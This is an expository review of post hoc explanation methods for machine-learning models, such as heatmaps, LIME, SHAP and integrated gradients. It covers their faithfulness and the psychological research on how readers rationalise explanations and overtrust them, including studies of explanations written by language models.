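# Post hoc explanations of machine-learning decisions and how people rationalise them

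## What a post hoc explanation is, and what its reader adds

A post hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output, produced after the output by a separate method or by the model itself. Engineers, doctors and regulators use these explanations because many current models are too complicated for a person to follow from input to output. An explanation may be a heatmap over an image, a ranked list of features or a few sentences of text. It is always partial, and readers tend to fill in what it leaves out.

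Suppose an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to photographs, labels a picture of a dog "Siberian husky". A second program then makes a heatmap, colouring the picture to show which parts the output depended on, and the colour falls on the dog's head. One reader concludes that the classifier detects the pale eyes and facial markings of the breed. Another concludes that it responds to sharp edges, of which a dog's head has many, and doesn't recognise the breed at all. Both explanations fit the heatmap, but they cannot both be true. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, printed a real case in which the heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" looked essentially the same on the same photograph, although nobody would use the dog's eyes and markings to explain the flute label.

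### Reading a model and explaining one

Some models need no separate explanation. Rudin describes a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested again after release, using three if-then rules about age and the number of past crimes. A judge could apply the rules by hand, and the reasons for any output are the rules that produced it. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use for the same purpose, takes more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin reports that the two are equally accurate.

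Researchers call a model like the three-rule one transparent or interpretable, and one like COMPAS a black box. A black box may be secret, or it may be too complicated for anyone to understand even with full access, as deep neural networks tend to be. Whether a model is transparent depends as much on its size as on its type. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposes a strict test, under which a model is transparent only if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Linear models with a great many inputs and very deep decision trees fail this test, although linear models and decision trees have a reputation for being readable.

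Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs an "explanation model", a simpler, readable approximation of the original. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, add that this second model typically learns from the black box's predictions rather than the original data, and that the black box still makes the decisions.

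Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. This holds for a substitute model meant to reproduce all of the original's behaviour. It has less force against a narrow report such as "the score falls when a grey square hides this patch", which can be exactly true while leaving most of the model undescribed. Narrow reports are weak because they leave so much for the reader to fill in.

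### The main kinds

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a heatmap over an image, a text or a curve. The most direct way to make one is to cover part of the input and see how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball stayed in view.

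In an invented example, a classifier gives a photograph of a dog in snow a score of 0.90 for "dog". The score drops to 0.35 when the snow is covered and to 0.88 when the dog's head is covered. Each region's attribution is the drop that covering it causes, so the snow gets 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and the head gets 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. On these figures, the classifier hardly uses the head. It may have learned to use the snow as a shortcut, which is an irrelevant feature that happened to go with the right answer in the training data. But the score may also have fallen only because a photograph with a large hole in it resembles nothing in the training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise this objection to perturbation tests generally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

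LIME applies the same idea to many patches at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide an image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random combinations of them and record the model's score for each altered image. They then fit a weighted sum to those scores, counting images close to the original more heavily, and use the fitted weights as the attributions. Formally, LIME selects the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the original model f, π weights each altered image by its closeness to the original, and Ω penalises complexity.

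Unlike single covering, SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, accounts for how the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. Suppose that covering both the snow and the head in the invented example leaves a score of 0.10. Revealing the snow then adds 0.55 if the head is already visible and 0.78 if it is not. Revealing the head adds 0.02 if the snow is already visible and 0.25 if it is not. SHAP averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be revealed, which gives the snow 0.665 and the head 0.135. These sum to 0.80, the difference in score between the picture with both covered and the picture with neither covered. (Actual SHAP estimates the model's average output when a feature's value is unknown, rather than using grey patches.) The head's share is nearly seven times what single covering gave it, but neither figure is wrong, because "contribution"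 has more than one reasonable definition.

Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with a tiny change in each pixel. A plain gradient can miss a feature that mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input has raised the output by the full amount. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank baseline, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual image:

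attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the image, x′ is the baseline and F is the model's output. The result in the example is 1, as it should be. In general, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′).

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that takes its gradients deeper inside an image network, at the last convolutional layer. Units there respond to large features, such as parts of objects, but still keep a rough position. The method calculates how strongly each of the layer's grids of activity affects the score for a label, adds the grids together with those weights, and discards any negative values. For two common networks, the resulting grid has only 14 by 14 cells, which are stretched over the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that such a map can locate the cat in a picture without making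 clear why the network predicts "tiger cat".

Concept-based explanations aim to fill that gap by showing which recognisable features the model used, often through other images that activate it similarly. *CRAFT* (2022), for example, aims to show both what those features are and where they appear in the image, whereas heatmaps show only where. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the analyst chooses a concept, such as stripes, and collects photographs of striped objects along with random photographs. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they cause inside the model, and the direction that separates them represents "striped". *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) presents reference images in which the model uses the same concept as in the image under study, but the reader still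 has to decide what those images have in common.

Finally, some post hoc explanations are written reasons. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chooses actions and a separate model learns to produce the explanations that human players had given for their own actions. Because the second model is trained to sound like the players, its sentences may describe poorly how the first model chose, even if they read naturally.

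### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Some studies, including *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), call it correctness or fidelity. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either one without the other.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is faithful but not plausible. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation described the classifier informatively, and it exposed the shortcut because these words were absurd reasons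 for calling a text atheist. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) mentions another case, an accurate explanation consisting of long lists of numbers that no human can interpret.

The same paper's example of the reverse is a concise summary in ordinary language that is unrelated to the calculations behind the prediction. In a harder case, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a simple model can predict the scores fairly well from race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. An explanation can therefore agree with a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced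 them.

Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure, because researchers can ask people. In *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and gave them a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly. The score is good evidence that the heatmaps highlighted the regions clinicians expected, but very little evidence about whether changing those regions would have changed the output. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to intervene on the model or the data. Baer and colleagues describe two approaches. Researchers can remove features in order of their attributed importance and track how the predictions degrade, or they can build artificial data in which the relevant feature is known in advance. The two approaches can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

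### From the model to the reader's decision

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) treats explanation as a sequence that succeeds when the model predicts accurately, the explanation is faithful and useful, and the user understands it. Failures at different points may amplify one another. Adding the display and the final decision gives five stages: the model, the explanation, the display, the reader's interpretation and the reader's decision.

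The model may be wrong, or it may be right because of a shortcut. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, lists surgical staples, pen annotations and scanner artefacts among the features that correlate with disease labels in training data. A faithful heatmap of a model that relied on staples would highlight them.

A post hoc explanation may misdescribe the model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) reports few cases where post hoc explanations are consistently faithful, and cites findings that faithfulness varies with task and model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to training, which optimises for prediction and does not tie the output to variables a person could understand. On this view, post hoc methods can succeed but are not guaranteed to, so researchers test whether an explanation map depends on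 the model at all.

Someone then has to decide what to display. Ribeiro and colleagues' image examples show only the patches that favour a label and grey out the rest, and Grad-CAM drops negative values, so neither picture shows the evidence against the label. Rudin objects to the custom of showing a heatmap only for the correct label, and a reader who saw the flute map next to the husky map would trust both less.

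Rationalisation occurs at the next link, where the reader turns coloured regions into a reason for the output. The reader rationalises when that reason is sensible but the evidence does not support it. Even careful people come close to this. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a photograph of an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network had labelled "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32 against 0.24 for the right answer. LIME marked the fretboard, and they wrote that this enhances trust because the network "is not acting in an unreasonable manner". The map supports the claim that the fretboard patches raised the score. It gives no evidence that the network mixed up the instruments because their fretboards look alike, as a person might, though this may be true. *TrustNet*, a paper on detecting stroke in CT scans, goes further. Where heatmaps covered visible areas of damaged tissue,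 it concludes that the decision "is driven by the actual brain ischemic lesion". The maps came from six images, and an overlap in position cannot establish what the model did with the tissue.

Several habits contribute to rationalisation. In projection, the reader assumes that the model reasons as she would. If she associates huskies with snow, she supposes that the classifier does too, and for the same reason. In substitution, she answers an easier question, "what matters to me in this picture?", instead of the one asked, "what influenced the model's output?" Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or weight evidence in favour of what one already believes, as when someone who trusts the classifier finds a reason to excuse its reliance on snow.

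The last link is the decision, usually measured by reliance, which is how far a person's decision follows the model's output. Reliance is a poor guide to understanding, because a doctor may misread a heatmap completely and still decide well if the model was right. Forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output from the explanation, is a closer measure. Baer and colleagues gave this task to 200 people, using a simulated classifier whose true rule the researchers knew. Even among participants given fully correct explanations, only some predicted well above chance, so a faithful explanation does not guarantee that its reader has understood.

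A reader's rationalisation differs from a false reason produced by a model, though the two may sound the same. In the invented dog example, a written explanation might attribute the score to the shape of the ears, even though covering the whole head moves the score by only 0.02. That explanation is false, but a reader who believes it has invented nothing. If a heatmap correctly marks the snow and the reader says that the classifier knows huskies live in cold places, the reader has added a claim that the heatmap does not support. A more faithful explanation method would correct the false text but would not stop the reader from adding that claim.

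### Where the worry comes from

Lipton saw advantages in post hoc explanation. It does not reduce predictive accuracy, and it is the only kind of interpretability that people themselves have, since the processes by which they decide and those by which they explain may be distinct. But he warned early on that designers who tune explanations to satisfy subjective demands might, deliberately or not, end up presenting "misleading but plausible explanations". He offered no experiment and argued by analogy with hiring and college admissions, where decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

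Babic and colleagues, writing about medical devices in the journal *Science*, put more weight on the user. They argue that post hoc rationales are not necessarily the actual reasons behind a prediction, or causally related to them, and so give a doctor a false impression of understanding the model better, which they call "ersatz understanding". (They also call the algorithm's own output a rationalisation, a different use of the word from the one above.) Users then add to the problem through narrative fallacies, combining and reframing explanations in misleading ways, so that even a credible explanation can take them further from the truth about the model. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more emphasis on clinical trials of how a device performs when its intended users operate it. They make an exception for researchers who use approximations to generate hypotheses they can then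 test.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without replicating a model's exact reasoning. They argue that it can still improve users' "functional understanding", make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since Hatherley and colleagues do not claim that these explanations open the black box. They disagree about what a reader can gain without opening it. Part of that disagreement is empirical, and turns on whether people who have seen the explanations can predict the model's behaviour better than people who have not.

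## Why an explanation convinces even when it says little

After reading an explanation of a model, people often feel that they understand it but cannot predict what it will do. That feeling comes partly from the explanation's content, and partly, it seems, from being given any reason at all. Psychologists looked for this effect decades before heatmaps were used to explain neural networks, and their results are more mixed than popular accounts suggest.

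### Empty reasons at a photocopier

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment in a university library. Experimenters asked 120 people who were about to use a photocopier if they could go first. They gave some people no reason, some an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", and others a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The empty reason adds no information, since everyone who wants a photocopier wants to make copies, so anyone who attended to its meaning should have responded as if no reason had been given. Langer and colleagues predicted that people would instead follow a script, a habitual sequence in which people agree to a favour when given a reason.

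They also varied the size of the favour. The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy, and the favour counted as small if the other person had more to copy than the experimenter. For small favours, 60% of people agreed to the bare request, 93% agreed after the empty reason and 94% after the real one. For large favours, 24% agreed whether they heard the bare request or the empty reason, and 42% agreed after the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people start to think when a favour takes more effort, and that the quality of the reason then matters.

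Popular accounts tend to leave out the study's results for large favours. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, discusses a business book that treats "because" as a magic word, and a paper in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people accepted almost any statement with the form of an explanation. Gelman says that people who repeat the story respond to surface features of the research, such as the name Harvard, without looking at the data.

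Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. In those groups, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 14 points. Across small and large favours combined, it raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 points. Langer's theory depends on the difference in effect between small and large favours, which Gelman calculates as 33 points with a standard error of 19. The experiment therefore can't reliably show that an empty reason works for small favours and fails for large ones.

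Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tested new wordings of Langer's photocopier request. In her first experiment, people complied less often when the reason was within the asker's control ("because I don't want to wait") than when it was not ("because I feel really sick"), so they had evidently listened to the reason. Two further experiments also did not reproduce Langer's result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than most readers took from the original study.

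Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) collected the later evidence in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*. They found one published direct replication, in which an empty reason worked better than no reason. The effect was large (d = 0.67, where d is the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them), but that study's researchers had excluded 34 of 163 participants. Two looser replications gave d values between 0.15 and 0.43. Heino and colleagues then ran their own trial with 280 Finnish vocational students who had agreed to wear an activity monitor. Half received daily text reminders, and half received reminders that opened with a reason. The median student wore the monitor for 4,909 minutes without the reasons and 4,808 minutes with them.

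On this evidence, people can probably be persuaded to do a small favour by an empty reason, though less often than the 93% reported. They may also comply without believing the reason. Someone who lets a stranger go first may have noticed that the reason was silly and not cared.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same illusion, describes their procedure. Participants first learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation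 of how each one worked, answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding of those items again.

Participants lowered their ratings after trying to write the explanations. Rozenblit and Keil also tested knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) and procedures (how to cook pasta), and people overestimated themselves less on all of these than on mechanisms. This suggests that the ratings didn't fall only because a hard test makes people more modest, and that people find it especially easy to feel sure about mechanisms.

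One possible reason is that people substitute an easier question for a harder one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Somebody who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. Ordinary English uses the same words for both questions, so a person may answer the easier one without noticing. Similarly, a reader who has learned that red patches on a heatmap raised the classifier's score knows how to use the heatmap, but may mistake this for knowing how the classifier recognises a dog.

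Receiving an explanation may make people overestimate their understanding even more. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners are particularly prone to this because they assume that understanding what happens on the surface means understanding the mechanism underneath. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. These are plausible extensions of the 2002 finding, but Rozenblit and Keil tested what people believed before anyone had explained anything to them.

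### Irrelevant brain science

For *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) wrote four explanations for each of 18 psychological findings and tested them on people. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they themselves know, which only restates the finding. Each explanation came in a plain version and in a version with an irrelevant remark that brain scans implicate circuits in the frontal lobe.

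The participants (81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts) rated how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Novices and students also gave higher ratings to explanations that included irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad. The irrelevant neuroscience did not raise experts' ratings, and it lowered their ratings of good explanations.

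*The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) described attempts to replicate this finding, and a related one about brain images, as largely unsuccessful. Later evidence supports a weaker version of the finding. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect on laypeople. The paper's own online experiment, with 430 people, confirmed that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. It did not confirm that bad explanations gained more than good ones, which was the most worrying part of the original result.

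Väth and colleagues also report how 887 undergraduates, over more than a decade of lectures, rated the curse-of-knowledge explanations on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 alone and 0.28 with irrelevant neuroscience added. The bad explanation averaged −0.04 without the neuroscience and 0.07 with it. So these students were not seduced by the neuroscience, although they rated only one of the 18 items and results varied widely between year groups. The pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings, far more than any group in the 2008 experiments supplied.

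In the same paper's online experiment, the bad explanations restated the result, yet their average rating was positive. They averaged 0.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.89 for good explanations, and even some experienced academics gave them top marks. This finding may matter more than the paper's better-known result. Similarly, "the classifier chose husky because it found husky-like features" is phrased as a reason but has almost no content. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that please readers without improving an explanation, including greater length and an empty label for the thing being explained.

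Weisberg and colleagues tested sentences, not pictures, so their findings can't be assumed to apply to heatmaps, even though heatmaps look a little like brain scans. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, reviewed the evidence on pictures and found little support for the claim that brain images have an inordinate influence on readers. Experiments with heatmaps are needed to show whether heatmaps persuade people too easily.

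### The first tests with AI systems

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues adapted Langer's photocopier experiment to software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw "placebic" explanations, which had the form of a reason but conveyed no information. People reported similar levels of trust with placebic and real explanations. However, each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference. The result is best read as a first sign that Langer's effect might also apply to explanations from machines.

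Michael Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth two years later, in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* They showed SHAP attributions to people without technical training, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 online. Each attribution covered a single prediction, and the participants had to work out for themselves how the model behaved in general. They became less confident in their understanding when the researchers examined it, as people had with zippers and can openers, even though these participants had explanations in front of them. More accurate attributions would not have closed the gap between understanding individual predictions and understanding the model's overall behaviour.

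### Written explanations by language models

Both experiments predate chatbots that give a fluent reason for almost any answer, whether or not the answer is right or the reason reflects how the model reached it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow an explanation of the problems but could not solve them. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, had got four right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each of its answers was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

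Each participant belonged to one of five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the raw text the model produced before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace, similar to what commercial chatbots display. The other two groups saw post hoc explanations by a different model, DeepSeek V3. These were either one-sided, arguing that the answer was correct, or two-sided, arguing for and against it. Everyone who saw an explanation also rated whether it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

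| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Every kind of explanation tested by Palod and colleagues helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, as measured by the gap between the rates at which they accepted each. The gap was 6 points for people who saw only the answer, 16 for those with one-sided explanations, and 21 for those with either reasoning traces or two-sided explanations. One-sided explanations raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they raised the acceptance of right answers by about 14. Reasoning traces raised the acceptance of right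 answers by a similar amount and did not change the acceptance of wrong ones. These results support a milder conclusion than the paper's own, which is that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations really improve people's judgement.

The study's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, points the same way. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who had no explanation, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 40.9% for two-sided ones. Palod and colleagues attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge, which left them almost guessing when they saw only an answer. Each group also made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to roughly four judgements and could easily be chance. The fall to 46.9% with two-sided explanations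 is larger, but still only about one standard error.

The helpfulness ratings are better evidence that explanations please people for the wrong reasons. Participants rated the one-sided explanations most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and the reasoning traces least helpful. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, whereas R1 generated the traces itself before answering. The traces may not faithfully record R1's computation, but they have at least some connection to it. Participants apparently took a good argument for the answer to be an account of how the AI reached it.

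Satisfaction was also a poor guide to correctness. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers whose reasoning traces they found helpful and judged 55.8% of them correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning, and these figures don't prove that satisfaction caused the mistakes. The experiment also didn't test whether participants understood R1, for example by asking them to predict its answer to a new problem.

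In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied the effect of adding written explanations to visual ones. They showed 128 people seven displays, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a circuit board. Each participant saw every display twice, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had seen the picture and some background about the task. Such displays are partly meant for managers and other non-specialists, and the text was meant to make them easier for these readers to understand. After each display, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with "I understand how the model works" and how far they trusted its prediction.

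With the text, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding ratings rose for all seven displays, and people who seldom used explanation tools gained most. An earlier sample of 63 people, who read texts by the older GPT-4o, showed much the same pattern. The rise in perceived understanding is therefore fairly secure. But Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants had learned anything about the models, could spot a wrong prediction, or would have acted on one. Citing Chromik's work, they accept that the text may have improved people's understanding or only given them the illusion of it. They recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

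One of the texts gives some reason to suspect an illusion of understanding. It accompanied a heatmap of a circuit board that the model had to classify as defective or not. The heatmap marked a connector in yellow. The text explained the colours, advised the inspector to look at the connector, and warned that the map shows neither why the anomaly occurred nor what type of defect it is. This is sensible guidance for using the heatmap, but it contains very little about how the model judges circuit boards. Yet agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.53 points for this display, more than for any other. Participants may have rated how well they could use the heatmap, confusing the ability to operate a device with knowledge of how it works.

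The same text also stated that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on faultless boards) from 88.6% to 96.3%. Truss and colleagues had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention such improvements when it had the figures. A person can reasonably trust a system more after reading that it works, without understanding it any better. In a statistical analysis, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in perceived trust. But the same people gave both ratings at the same time, and Truss and colleagues note that the analysis does not establish a causal mechanism.

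Participants also spent only about 5% longer on pages with the six-part text than on pages without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They must have skimmed the text or spent less time on the picture, which is not what one would expect of people working out how a model behaves.

### When the answer is cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose how much to engage with explanations and are not simply gullible about them. Checking an answer takes effort and agreeing takes almost none, so people will agree with a wrong answer whenever checking is too much trouble. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong outputs, if it makes checking easier. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, people will ignore it and accept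 the answer anyway.

Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In a hard maze, highlighting the path to the suggested exit reduced over-reliance compared with giving the suggestion alone. Solving the maze takes a long time, but anyone can check a highlighted path by following it to see whether it runs into a wall. Explanations that were harder to follow reduced over-reliance less, and a larger reward for correct answers made people more careful. Similarly, in Langer's study, people seemed to start weighing the reason for a request when the favour was large enough to inconvenience them.

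The effort of checking an AI's answer may explain much of why explanations have had disappointing results. Palod and colleagues cite experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that most explanations fail to improve decisions because they do not help people verify the answer, and that in many tasks no explanation could. For example, a feature attribution for a loan decision may show that income counted heavily, but not whether the applicant will repay.

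Palod and colleagues deliberately made answers hard to check in their experiment, which limits what it can show about everyday use. But participants also rated how familiar each problem was. Those who said they knew the answer judged 80% of cases correctly with no explanation. Among those who said they could not solve the problem, the figure was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation and 58.9% with a reasoning trace. The 80% is approximate because few cases were familiar, but knowing the subject seems to have helped more than any of the explanations.

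Written explanations can make answers easier to check if they point to outside evidence. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues on general-knowledge questions, in which explanations by language models increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, whereas links to sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Chenglei Si and colleagues compared explanations with a search engine in a fact-checking task with 80 crowd workers. People who read the explanations worked faster than those who used the search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving arguments on both sides reduced this overreliance but did not make people significantly more accurate than the search engine did.

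Explanations that make an answer easy to check improve people's decisions, which is enough for many purposes, but they do much less to help people understand the program. A person who follows the highlighted path through a maze and hits a wall knows that the suggested exit is wrong, but learns nothing about how the program chose it. Heatmaps on medical images seldom allow even that kind of check. If the colour falls on a shadow in the left lung, the doctor knows where to look, but she still has to read the X-ray to find out whether the shadow is pneumonia.

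## How an explanation can look right without reflecting the model

A doctor who finds pneumonia under the coloured patch of a heatmap on an X-ray has learned that the patient is ill, but she may feel that she has also confirmed the heatmap's explanation of the classifier's decision, because the colour fell where she would have looked. How strongly that match supports the explanation depends on how often the colour would fall there even if the classifier used something else. Suppose that 95% of heatmaps look right when a classifier uses the diseased tissue, and 90% look right when it uses something else. A heatmap that looks right then multiplies the odds that the classifier uses the tissue by 95/90, or about 1.06. A doctor who thought this was 50% likely should raise her estimate to about 51%.

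These figures are invented, and the true ones will differ between classifiers. But researchers can make heatmaps for networks that have learned nothing useful and check whether those heatmaps also look right.

### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in two ways whether heatmaps depend on what a neural network has learned. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first test, they took a trained photograph classifier, replaced the weights of its top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, and made a new heatmap of the same photograph. They repeated this with each block of layers further down, keeping the earlier ones randomised, through 17 stages until nothing the network had learned was left. In the second test, they randomised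 one layer at a time and left the rest unchanged. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal in these tests.

In the other experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of images of handwritten digits and of clothing, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained networks until they got more than 95% of the training images right. The networks could do this only by memorising, and on new images they did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared these networks' heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels. They explain the logic with a medical example. If an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it can't have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

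They compared the maps by eye and with several measures of similarity. One measure, rank correlation, is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They calculated it with and without the signs of the attributions, which are positive for pixels that raise the model's score and negative for pixels that lower it.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
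|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients and gradient × input | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still marked most of the digit |

Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Guided backpropagation calculates gradients from the output back to the image but discards negative values along the way, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed when the model's weights were random.

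In an integrated gradients heatmap for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised. Yet the signed rank correlation with the original heatmap, which takes account of whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, had dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Many heatmaps show only the strength of each attribution, so a reader would not notice that different pixels now counted for and against the prediction.

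Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the table suggests. On one of the similarity scores, which compares local patterns of light and dark, Grad-CAM's maps for the photograph classifier stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's.

### Why traced edges look like reasons

Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the problem to how image networks are built. These networks slide small filters across the picture, and each filter unit switches on or off depending on the pixels beneath it. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting that pixel to units that are on. The gradient is therefore the same across an evenly coloured area, where neighbouring units are all in the same state, and changes at an edge, where some units are on and others off.

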